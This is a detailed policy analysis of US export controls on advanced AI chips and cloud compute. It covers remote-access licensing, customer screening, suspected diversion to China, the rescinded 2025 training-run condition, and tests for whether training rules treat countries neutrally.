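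In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security tells data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. This includes checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in restricted countries, which is broader than the licence test. A Singapore cloud customer with a 30% Chinese shareholder may need no licence because its headquarters and ultimate parent are in Singapore, but the supplier must still investigate the shareholder to establish that.

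Under the *de minimis* rule, US export law normally does not cover foreign-made products with only a small share of controlled US parts. Morrison Foerster reports that companies cannot rely on this rule when they know the product will serve a data center covered by the new control. In that case, a foreign manufacturer cannot avoid the control by building a US-origin chip into its own server.

#### When the customers change later

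A data center that has no restricted customers when its chips arrive may sign one a year later. BIS treats this as an in-country transfer. If an operator begins to provide restricted companies with computing power above the threshold, BIS requires whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, to get a licence, even if they took no part in the original purchase.

Like a condition in a Data Center VEU letter, this provision gives the operator a continuing duty that depends on whom it serves. The operator has this duty without having applied for or signed anything, because the duty attaches to the chips. This includes chips made in Taiwan, since BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing.

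Operators that already served restricted companies above the threshold when the rule appeared have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. AIAIAI.FYI gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. Under the regulation, an operator that misses it will "face future export restrictions". That wording leaves the restrictions unspecified. Like the threat to revoke a Data Center VEU, it also does little to deter an operator that has finished buying chips.

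Morrison Foerster reads the regulation as allowing 90 days for existing computing services and a separate 30 days for qualifying shipments that were already on their way. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the 90 days less precisely, as time for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales.

BIS will review licence applications for rentals case by case. That is milder than the presumption of denial it stated in January 2026 for physical shipments to restricted companies outside China. So the Singapore subsidiary would probably be refused a licence to buy even one chip, but it could rent 700 H100s without a licence and would have a reasonable chance of permission to rent 2,000. The government has brought the two kinds of control closer together, but a restricted company can still get much more computing power by renting chips than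 by buying them.

#### The five added countries

The second main part of the rule is a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which applies regardless of who the data center's customers are. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warns that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the export control system.

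Accounts differ on who must file the reports required for the US-company exemption. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, writes that the exempt companies file them. Morrison Foerster says the exporter, reexporter or transferor must file them, which fits how export law usually works.

The exemption applies only to the five-country requirement. An American cloud company in Malaysia can receive 5,000 chips without a licence, but its suppliers appear to need one under section 744.24 if they know that it will rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary. A Malaysian cloud company needs a licence for its first chip, even if all its customers are local hospitals. The November rule therefore treats both data center owners and their customers differently depending on nationality.

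### The exemption for recommender systems

An exemption in the rule lets a restricted company use the computing power for a "commercial recommender system" without a licence because, as BIS puts it, these functions "do not pose the same national security threat". Recommender systems predict which product a shopper will buy or which video a viewer will watch, and large online companies use many advanced chips to train and run them.

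Suppose a Chinese online retailer rents 5,000 H100s in Thailand. The remote-access rule requires a licence if the retailer uses them to train a language model, but not if it uses them to rank products. An operator that relies on the exemption therefore has to know something about what its customer is computing, which neither the headquarters test nor the TPP threshold requires.

That information is hard to get because recommenders and language models run on the same chips, and engineers now build some recommenders from transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots. The operator could accept a written promise from the retailer or ask for records of its computing jobs. But a promise might go out of date. If the retailer switched its 5,000 chips to a language model, the provision on changes of use would seem to require a licence at that point, even though the operator had signed no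 new customer. Morrison Foerster says it is also unclear how the exemption interacts with the 90-day deadline for existing services.

BIS's reason for the exemption is also open to question. In the same document, it lists "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers of letting restricted companies use powerful AI. A social media recommender decides which posts millions of people see, so a hostile government with influence over one could use it to spread disinformation. BIS's judgment makes more sense for online shops than for social media, and for threats such as weapons design and cyberattacks than for disinformation.

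The exemption is a useful precedent for a rule on training runs in that BIS has accepted that a data center's duties can depend on the type of computation, and has left companies to tell one type from another. But a customer benefits from the exemption by showing that its work is harmless, so it has a reason to give the operator evidence. Under an activity condition triggered by a large training run, a customer that wanted to avoid scrutiny would have a reason to give as little evidence as possible.

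Workload also matters only for restricted companies, so nobody would have to ask what the French laboratory was training on the same 5,000 chips.

### Screening duties in the January 2026 rule for China

Ten months earlier, in January 2026, BIS had set different customer duties for chips going to China itself. That rule allowed case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance, with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory.

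This rule allows Chinese customers in principle, so the screening targets particular Chinese users. The exporter must certify that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons work, and that nobody on the Entity List or in certain other prohibited groups will get remote access to them. It must also describe to BIS how the Chinese recipient checks its own customers.

If the recipient plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must list any intended remote users who are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of them. The November rule covers all of the more than 20 D:5 countries, so an Iraqi or Lebanese company is a restricted customer under that rule without appearing on the January list. However, the January list includes users who are merely located in one of the eight places, such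 as the Shanghai office of a German carmaker, which would not be a restricted company under the November rule.

The January rule also follows the models that customers train. If the Chinese recipient rents out its chips, the exporter must verify two promises about them:

- Neither the recipient nor the companies renting from it will transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to any end user that the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS authorizes it.
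- They will not give prohibited parties remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips, whether directly or indirectly.

These promises cover a case that the 2024 sample conditions left open, in which someone benefits from the finished model without having access to the chips. Read literally, the first promise would stop a developer that rents H200s in China from publishing its model's weights for anyone to download, since it could not name every recipient in advance. BIS did not discuss open publication in the rule and may not have intended that result. The promise is one of the few duties in the chip rules that depend on what happens to a trained model. It applies to models of any size and recipients of any nationality, but binds only users of chips sold to China under these licences.

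BIS requires much stricter checks on the hardware than on the customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment to confirm the chips' speed. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale. No independent body has to examine the recipient's customer checks. The exporter describes them based on what the recipient tells it, and BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certification by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. The exporter therefore certifies facts about remote users in another country that it has little means of checking. The law firm ArentFox Schiff warned exporters of "certification risk" in the title of its alert, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

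Under the two rules, a company in Shenzhen can apply for H200s at home and get case-by-case review, but its Singapore subsidiary faces a presumption of denial for the same chips, because BIS kept the stricter policy for Chinese-owned companies outside China. One possible reason is that a network of subsidiaries in other countries would have made two of the January rule's conditions harder to enforce. The first requires chips to come directly from the United States, where the laboratories can test them. The second caps exports of a chip model to China and Macau at half the total TPP shipped to American customers.

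### Megaspeed and the evidence of diversion

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, became the best-known suspected case of diversion in November 2026. Stan reports that US officials suspect it of passing on Nvidia chips. According to Johnson, reports linked the company to $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia and suggested that some of the chips may have gone to China. The Information, which also covered the drafting of the rule in *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, ran a headline that refers to more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. The two figures may measure different things, since not all the chips in Megaspeed's deals necessarily reached China.

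These reports describe suspicion and scrutiny, not a finding by a court or BIS that Megaspeed broke the law. They also do not establish which of the three problems the case involves. If the company shipped chips to China, it needed a licence. If it instead kept the chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese companies before November 2026, BIS's published opinions had treated that activity as outside the controls.

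Press reports do not agree on the company's nationality either. Stan calls Megaspeed a Singapore company, and Johnson calls it a Chinese one. Under the November rule, whether anyone needs a licence to provide Megaspeed with large amounts of computing power would depend on its headquarters and ultimate parent, which neither description establishes.

Nanos and colleagues give the largest published estimate of total diversion. They estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. That is enough for roughly a million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling and a share of the server. Part of the evidence comes from public trade statistics, in which China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records where a shipment goes first, while China records where the goods were made,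 so the difference suggests that servers travelled through other countries.

The statistics do not separate AI chips from ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China, so Nanos and colleagues looked at prices. Servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server, and the average rose sharply in 2026. The researchers estimated the suspect trade visible in public data at about $11 billion or more for the year.

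The price evidence makes large-scale diversion likely, but the estimated total is less certain. SemiAnalysis sells data on chip supply and bases part of its estimate on private sources that outsiders cannot check. Some of the gap between the Chinese and Taiwanese figures could also be legal trade, because an H200 made in Taiwan and exported from the United States under the January rule would probably appear in Chinese statistics as Taiwanese.

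If the estimate is roughly right, the first of the three problems is far from solved. Limits on rented computing power don't affect chips that have already reached China, and duties on data center operators can't apply to a building whose owner never deals with BIS.

### Objections from industry and the government's answers

The comment period is still open, so BIS has not formally answered most objections, but it anticipated several of them in its explanation of the rule.

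Companies' first complaint is that the rule came as a surprise. Many operators signed Chinese customers when BIS's opinions placed cloud services outside the controls, and some borrowed money to build data centers, relying on those contracts. BIS answers that the rule is "a logical extension of existing controls", since shipping the same chips to the same companies already required a licence. That is a fair argument for the policy, but it does little to help operators that relied on the earlier opinions. BIS's contested claims about the legality of earlier rentals could also expose companies to penalties for past conduct.

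The main technical complaint is about the threshold. Morrison Foerster expects the 12,000,000 TPP figure and the method of adding up linked sites to be key subjects for comments. A few hundred chips is a small part of a modern data center, and a company that rents that many may be doing routine business computing. BIS replies that this much computing power is enough to train or run advanced models that could support military and intelligence work. The recommender exemption and case-by-case review let BIS allow some commercial uses, but each case that is not exempt requires an application.

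Others object to how the government made the rule. It took effect without prior public comment, a procedure that Johnson notes agencies often reserve for emergencies. The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts export rules from the usual notice requirements. BIS also stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the text. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. This may affect how well BIS can interpret the rule's unclear parts, such as how to count small customers.

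The early commercial effects appear to be large. Nanos and colleagues cite press reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Banks reportedly paused loans for related projects, and some data centers with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule. Some of that business may come back once suppliers get licences. The government intended the rule to stop any of it that would have given restricted companies large amounts of computing power.

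Chinese developers may also adapt in ways that reduce the benefit. SemiAnalysis expects they could move training to data centers inside China and use foreign ones to run their finished models, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The remote-access threshold applies to both training and running models, so a developer running a popular model abroad could still need a licence. Training in China would depend on Chinese-made chips, diverted chips, and the H200s that BIS now considers for export.

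## The 2025 condition on training advanced models

In January 2025, BIS wrote a condition that depended on how large a model someone trained, unlike the customer conditions described so far. It was in Supplement No. 10 to part 748, a set of 19 guidelines for approved operators that BIS added as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. Paragraph 7 required operators to get BIS's permission for some training runs of 10^26 operations or more, depending on where the chips were and where the developer had its headquarters.

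Both tests used the same list of countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the rule, listed the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. References below to the "listed countries" mean these 19. Poland and the United Arab Emirates were not on the list.

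### The Universal and National authorizations

The Universal VEU (UVEU) and the National VEU (NVEU) differed in who could apply, where they applied and how many chips they allowed:

| | UVEU | NVEU |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country | Companies from anywhere except Macau and D:5 countries |
| Where it applied | Any country except Macau and D:5 countries, with 180 days' notice of each new data center | One country, with a separate authorization for each further country |
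| Limit on chips | A share of the company's own total | A fixed ceiling for each company in each country |

The company that owned the chips had to apply, and any other company that operated them needed an authorization too. This largely settled whether an operator could put its servers in another company's building. BIS was again inconsistent about host governments. Section 748.15 said that the United States "may" seek assurances from a host government before approving an NVEU, but paragraph 12 of the supplement made an arrangement between the two governments a condition of eligibility.

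A UVEU holder could place no more than 25% of its computing power outside the listed countries, and no more than 7% in any one unlisted country. A holder headquartered in the United States also had to keep at least half of its computing power there. BIS measured these shares in TPP and counted the chips of the whole corporate group. An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of 1,000,000 H100s could put up to 500,000 abroad, including up to 250,000 in unlisted countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them, such as the UAE.

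BIS set a ceiling for NVEU holders of 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in the first quarter of 2025, rising to 5.064 billion (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. As an Emirati company, Sahra could only have applied for an NVEU, and its 20,000 chips would have used about half of the first ceiling.

BIS meant the ceilings to keep each NVEU holder about a year, or one generation of models, behind the largest clusters, but they still allowed enough chips for a training run of 10^26 operations. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 40,000 H100s would finish such a run in about 73 days, and 320,000 would finish it in about nine. Limits on quantity could slow training at that scale, but only a condition on use could stop an approved operator from doing it.

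### What counted as a 4E091 model

Paragraph 7 applied to models in classification 4E091, which BIS created in the same rule. The classification covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations, unless an exemption applied. BIS called the number of operations a reasonable proxy for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

The count included the initial training and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and preparing data. BIS's example gives the formula used earlier, 6 × N × D. By that formula, a model with 1 trillion parameters would reach the threshold after about 16.7 trillion tokens.

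Developers can also train a small model on text written by a larger one, which passes on some of the larger model's ability with much less computation. BIS added a counting rule for this. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training it too. For example, if a laboratory trained a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, half of them on text from a closed model that had taken 8 × 10^25, the total would be at least 1.2 × 10^26, and the new model would fall under 4E091.

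#### Open weights

BIS exempted models whose weights the developer had published. It judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for now, and it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

A developer could also train a published model further without bringing it under 4E091, up to a limit of 25% of the training operations or a fixed number, whichever was higher. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave that number as 2 × 10^25 in the preamble and 2.5 × 10^25 in the regulation. The difference would matter for a published model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, 25% of which is 2 × 10^25. Training it with another 2.2 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 1.02 × 10^26, would exceed the limit in the preamble but not the one in the regulation, which would normally prevail.

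Progress in open models would also have raised the threshold for closed ones. BIS exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the best published methods would need to match the most capable open model. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a closed model when a better one was free to download.

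It is less clear how paragraph 7 applied to a developer that planned to publish its model but had not finished training it. In CustomsMobile's reprint, the supplement ends with an exemption for the "intentional publication" of weights, data or code. The exemption covers publication, but weights are unpublished during training, so on a literal reading a laboratory in Abu Dhabi would have needed permission to train a model it was free to publish afterwards.

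### Paragraph 7, clause by clause

The condition covered the approved operator and "all subsidiary and parent entities". An American cloud company that wanted a UVEU for a data center in Malaysia therefore had to accept paragraph 7 for its entire group, including its sites in the United States. Chips that stay in the United States need no export license, so BIS was using export controls to set terms for domestic data centers.

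Operators could not conduct the covered training "without authorization from BIS". The supplement gave no criteria for granting authorization and no deadline for a decision.

The words "in whole or in part" kept companies from avoiding the condition by splitting a training run across locations. An American operator that carried out 90% of a run in Texas and 10% in Abu Dhabi would still have needed permission.

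Under the location test, an operator needed permission to train a 4E091 model outside the listed countries. The text is ambiguous when the operator only rents out the chips. If the French developer trained such a model at Sahra's site, BIS would probably have treated Sahra as training it, and Sahra would have needed permission even though its customer was French. Paragraph 7 supports this reading because it describes an operator as training a model "as Infrastructure-as-a-Service", the industry's term for renting out computing power. One could still argue that only the developer was doing the training.

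Under the headquarters test, an operator in any country needed permission to rent out chips for a company's 4E091 training run if the company was headquartered outside the listed countries. Paragraph 7 did not mention the customer's ultimate parent, so an Emirati group's subsidiary would pass if it really ran its business from Berlin. The rule also did not define "headquartered".

### Four training runs

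In these four examples, each run exceeds 10^26 operations, the model's weights are closed, no other exemption applies, and the company that runs the data center is an approved operator:

| Training run | Are the chips in a listed country? | Is the developer's headquarters in one? | Permission needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American company trains in the UAE | No | Yes | Yes |
| An Emirati laboratory rents chips in the United States | Yes | No | Yes |
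| A Polish laboratory rents chips in Germany | Yes | No | Yes |
| A German laboratory trains at home | Yes | Yes | No |

Although the company was American, it needed permission because its chips were outside the United States. It could have run the same job in Texas without permission.

In the Emirati laboratory's case, paragraph 7 did not apply if the American data center's owner was not an approved operator. The laboratory would still have needed a licence to send the finished weights to Abu Dhabi, and BIS's policy was to presume denial. BIS also told cloud companies to ask such customers whether they planned to export the model, and warned that companies that ignored the risk might be helping to break the law.

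The Polish laboratory would have needed permission even if the German data center had no VEU. German companies could get advanced chips under a licence exception, but only if they certified that they would not rent them to companies from unlisted countries for 4E091 training. That certification did cover companies whose ultimate parents were in those countries, so it would also have applied to the Emirati group's subsidiary in Berlin.

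The German laboratory could train a model of any size at home, and its suppliers could use the same licence exception.

Paragraph 7 did not apply to an operator that got its chips some other way. BIS planned to approve ordinary licences for up to 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for each unlisted country between 2025 and 2027. It also let a company receive about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The chips from one year's allowance would need nearly five years to complete 10^26 operations, while 50,000 H100s in one data center would need about two months. BIS could have put a training condition in an individual licence, but the regulation did not require one.

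### Fine-tuning and inference

Paragraph 7 allowed operators to fine-tune a 4E091 model for any customer and in any permitted country if the extra training took no more than 25% of the original operations. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the allowance was

0.25 × 2 × 10^26 = 5 × 10^25 operations

Sahra's 20,000 chips would need a little over ten weeks to do that much work at 40% of peak speed. The allowance was therefore far larger than a business needs to adapt a model to its own documents, and a developer could have used it to improve the model's abilities substantially. A developer that used half as many operations for later training as for the original run would have exceeded the allowance.

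BIS did not specify how the condition applied to repeated fine-tuning. After the first round, the model in the example has been trained with 2.5 × 10^26 operations. If that version counted as the "original" for the next round, the new allowance would be 6.25 × 10^25 operations, and a developer could keep increasing the model's total training compute by 25% each round. BIS presumably meant all the rounds to share one allowance.

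Paragraph 7 did not restrict inference (running a trained model). An operator could rent out chips for inference or offer a model through an application programming interface (API), which sends customers the model's answers without giving them its weights. BIS added that it would prohibit these services only if "equivalent restrictions" applied to computing in the United States.

Paragraph 7 ruled out restricting Sahra's inference business unless a US law or rule placed a similar restriction on data centers in the United States. If Congress had later required those data centers to get approval before running very large numbers of AI agents, for example, BIS could have imposed a similar requirement on Sahra.

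This clause came closer to equal treatment than anything else in the supplement. But it compared places rather than nationalities, so an American rule that applied only to foreign customers might have counted as equivalent. BIS could also have amended the clause. Above all, BIS did not extend the principle to training. American companies could train 4E091 models at home without permission, while paragraph 7 required permission for the same work in Abu Dhabi.

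### Where operators could keep model weights

Under paragraph 8, an approved operator could store the weights of a 4E091 model in a listed country. It could also store them in any other country except Macau and the D:5 countries, but only at a facility that met the supplement's main security standards and was owned or operated by a company from a listed country.

This made the allowances for fine-tuning and inference much less useful to Sahra, an Emirati company with an Emirati site, because chips cannot run or fine-tune a model without access to its weights. Sahra could rent out chips to run open models and smaller closed ones, but it could not host a closed 4E091 model from an American developer, although an American cloud company with a data center nearby could.

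#### The security baseline

The security standards were much more specific than those of 2024, when each applicant proposed its own measures. Data centers had to meet requirements consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's programme for approving the cloud services it uses. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The main server areas could have no windows, and the building needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.

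Operators also had to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a restricted country. People who had worked for restricted companies needed extra vetting.

BIS required model weights to be kept on dedicated storage devices that held no other organization's data. Operators had to limit how fast information could leave through each connection to the weights. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the whole model within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API. A model with 1 trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Extracting it in six months would take roughly 127 kilobytes per second, less than an ordinary video call can use. Most practical connections would therefore have needed the API restriction.

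In the same rule that added the training condition, BIS dropped the half-yearly description of computing use it had required in 2024, which was the regular report most likely to reveal a breach. It asked only NVEU holders for customer lists. Operators still had to log usage, keep records for five years and tell BIS if they failed to meet a requirement, so enforcement would have depended on audits and self-reporting.

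### An activity condition with exemptions by country

Paragraph 7 was an activity condition because a training run of a certain size triggered the duty. It applied to American companies abroad, and BIS did not limit it to restricted companies or military work. Its scope was therefore broader than that of the remote-access rule of November 2026.

But BIS exempted training runs from paragraph 7 based on the developer's country. If the German and Polish laboratories used the same chips in the same building to train identical models, only the Polish one would need permission. The exemption also did not depend on how safely a developer worked, so paragraph 7 required permission from a careful laboratory outside the listed countries but not from a careless one inside them. The condition controlled where the most advanced models were made and which companies made them.

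### BIS's reasons and the objections

That matched the stated purpose of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS argued that sending advanced models, or the means to make them, to any foreign country raised the risk of theft, even if the country was a close ally. A thief can copy model weights and send them around the world instantly, and nobody can recall them after a single leak. BIS also cited reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. It expected that a gradual spread of the technology would give governments time to study each generation of models and develop safeguards.

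Besides security, BIS wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI, and it chose the listed countries partly because it expected companies there to use AI in ways that served shared foreign policy interests. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes an aim of keeping most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries. The risk of theft can justify strict security at a site in Warsaw, but it explains less well why a Polish laboratory should need permission to train in a secure building in Frankfurt, unless BIS was concerned about what would happen to the weights afterwards.

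The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all of the American chip industry by revenue, made the most detailed public case against the rule. It complained that BIS had not formally consulted the industry and had drawn up a new list of trusted countries when the EAR already had several. It noted that the new list omitted NATO allies such as Poland and Czechia. The association counted more than twenty excluded allies, but the list omits 19 of NATO's 32 members.

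Allied governments also objected, according to Morrison Foerster, which does not name them. The Polish example shows what was at stake for them, because Poland and Germany share a single market, where a Polish company can normally buy services in Germany on the same terms as a German one.

BIS had offered excluded countries two ways to get more chips. It could double a country's allocation under ordinary licences if the government gave security assurances, though it had named no such country when it published the rule. Companies in excluded countries could also apply for an NVEU. Neither route changed paragraph 7, so a Polish operator with an NVEU would still have needed permission to train a 4E091 model in Poland. The objection about allies was therefore strong, and BIS never fully answered it.

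The Semiconductor Industry Association also argued that the UVEU would create a "global oligopoly" of large cloud companies. Percentage limits do favour larger companies. A company with 1,000,000 H100s could put 70,000 of them in the UAE under a UVEU, while one with 50,000 could put only 3,500 there. But the smaller company could apply for an NVEU instead, which would have allowed it 40,000 there from the start. It would have had to apply separately for each country, and might have had to wait for an agreement between governments.

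The association also objected that customers would turn to Chinese suppliers, citing the expansion of Alibaba and Huawei into foreign cloud markets. This expansion shows that customers had alternatives for ordinary cloud services, but not that either company could supply enough computing power abroad for a training run of 10^26 operations. The association mainly discussed chip sales and did not address paragraph 7 directly.

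After the change of administration, BIS sided with the critics, calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to hold back American innovation, as Jenner & Block report. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement "in the future," according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Pillsbury reports that Congress's audit office later found that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the law that requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress.

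The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not enforce the condition. When it formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it stated that the rule "has never been enforced". It also removed classification 4E091, so paragraph 7 no longer has any models to apply to. No developer is publicly known to have asked for permission under paragraph 7, so it is not known what BIS would have required before allowing a large training run.

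## What would make a training rule nationality-neutral

The simplest way to fix the 2025 condition would be to delete its list of countries. The Polish and German laboratories would then have the same duty for the same training run. A nationality-neutral rule needs at least this change, because its trigger, duties and exemptions cannot depend on the country of the developer, its owner, its staff or the data center. But nationality can still affect how a rule applies even if the rule never mentions it, for example through the choice of who must obey it or the way officials handle applications.

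### The parts of a training rule

A training rule has a trigger, usually a number of computing operations. It imposes a duty, such as giving notice or getting permission, on a party that may be the developer or the company that runs the chips. Most rules also have exemptions, and all need a penalty for violations.

Any part of a training rule can favour one country. The trigger can mention foreign customers, and an exemption can list allies. Bias in the sanction is the easiest to overlook. A threat to stop chip deliveries matters far more to Sahra, which needs American permission to buy chips, than to a data center in Germany, which doesn't.

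### Four tests

Under the wording test, which is the simplest, a training rule is nationality-neutral if its text leads to the same result when only the country of the developer, its owner, its staff or the data center changes.

A rule passes the coverage test if two laboratories that carry out the same training run in different countries both have to obey it in practice. It fails if an equally large run elsewhere would not be covered. A rule can pass even if most of the developers it covers are American or Chinese, since those countries may have most of the large runs.

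The permission test concerns how officials decide. Published criteria, a deadline and written reasons make it hard for them to treat two similar applicants differently. A rule that requires only notice leaves officials fewer decisions to get wrong.

The purpose test is whether the rule is meant to make training safer or to keep one country ahead of another. Governments often want both, and their motives are hard to observe, so a practical check is whether better safety work would change how the rule treats a developer. If a developer can satisfy the rule only by moving its headquarters, safety is probably not the main purpose.

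A rule can pass one test and fail another:

- Suppose every approved operator must report runs above 10^26 operations. The wording is neutral, but only companies that need American permission for their chips would seek approval, so coverage is not.
- Suppose every developer in the world needs a permit, and officials answer French applicants in a week and Emirati applicants in a year. The rule passes on wording and coverage and fails on permission.
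- Suppose a treaty bans any run larger than the largest American one so far. It applies to everyone, and it preserves the American lead.

### Four real rules

The European Union and California have adopted rules for developers of large models. In 2024 the US government proposed two rules of its own. BIS's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) would have required US developers to report large training runs. A Department of Commerce proposal (2024) would have required US cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs.

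| Rule | Trigger | Who must act | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations | Providers that put the model on the EU market | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Developers, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
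| BIS developer proposal | A run above 10^26 operations, or a very large computing cluster | US persons | Not known to be final |
| Commerce cloud proposal | Training of a large model that could aid cyberattacks, with the threshold left for later | US cloud providers, about foreign customers | Not known to be final |

Both American proposals implemented parts of an executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists both as not enacted, the cloud proposal in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) and the developer proposal in a separate entry (2024).

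#### The EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the 10^25 threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

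These duties apply wherever the provider is based, so a French and an American company selling similar models in Europe have the same obligations, except that a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. This requirement fails a strict wording test, but the failure is minor because the representative gives the Commission someone to contact and the safety duties stay the same.

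Coverage under the EU AI Act depends mainly on whether a model is offered in the European market. The Act would cover a laboratory that trained a model in Abu Dhabi and sold it in Paris, but mostly not one that trained in Paris and offered its model only in Asia. This is neutral between developers, but it means the Act regulates selling models more than training them.

The EU AI Act doesn't require providers to get permission to train. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides whether to accept that argument, so the permission test does apply to that decision. The Act's stated purposes are safety, fundamental rights and a working European market. Developers can meet their duties through better safety work, which is good evidence that rivalry isn't the Act's main aim.

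#### SB 53

California's law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

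The California law passes the wording test because its duties don't depend on any country. Its revenue limit separates large companies from small ones, whatever their nationality. Its coverage is less certain, because although the definition of a developer does not require an office in California, the state could have trouble enforcing the law against a foreign laboratory with no staff, assets or sales there. In practice the law is most effective against companies with a strong connection to California, which include several of the leading American developers.

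California's law does not require anyone to get the state's permission to train an AI model, and the duties it imposes concern catastrophic risk. The legislature also praised California's leadership in AI, but none of the duties protect that lead.

#### The proposal for US developers

BIS would have required "covered U.S. persons" to report each quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations that they had carried out or planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions about the training, the security of the weights and the results of red-teaming (testing a model by trying to make it misbehave). Developers would have had 30 days to answer, but would not have needed approval for the runs.

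The proposal also covered anyone who acquired a computing cluster with fast internal connections and a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second. At 16-bit precision, reaching that speed takes about 100,000 of the chips in the Sahra example, five times as many as Sahra has. A cluster of that size could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days at 40% of peak speed.

The definition of a US person included citizens, permanent residents, organizations formed under US law and anyone located in the United States. A Chinese company's American subsidiary would therefore have had to report, and so would an American company's branch in Abu Dhabi. The American company's separately incorporated Emirati subsidiary probably would not have had to, unless the parent conducted the run itself. The rule failed the wording and coverage tests, although it put the burden on Americans rather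 than foreigners.

BIS had mixed purposes in asking for the reports. It asked about dangers that matter whoever builds the model, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication. But it also wanted to make sure that American models were available to the US defence industry, and its press release linked the reports to "furthering America's technological leadership". A foreign laboratory would have good reason to hesitate before giving BIS the same information.

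BIS expected the thresholds to cover no more than 15 companies and estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if all 15 reported. The reporting burden was therefore not a serious obstacle to a notice rule for the largest training runs, at least by the government's estimate.

#### The proposal for US cloud companies

The cloud proposal instead targeted foreign malicious cyber activity, according to BIS's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024). A provider would have had to report a covered transaction within 15 days of its occurring or of learning about it. According to AGORA's copy of the proposal, the report would have included the customer's name, owners, payment details and internet addresses, along with the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the security of the weights.

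The rule did not apply if the customer and everyone who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it were US persons, so it failed the wording test. It also failed the coverage test, because an American developer could rent the same chips for the same run without a report. The rule treated French and Chinese developers alike, so it applied to foreigners in general, not specifically to rivals.

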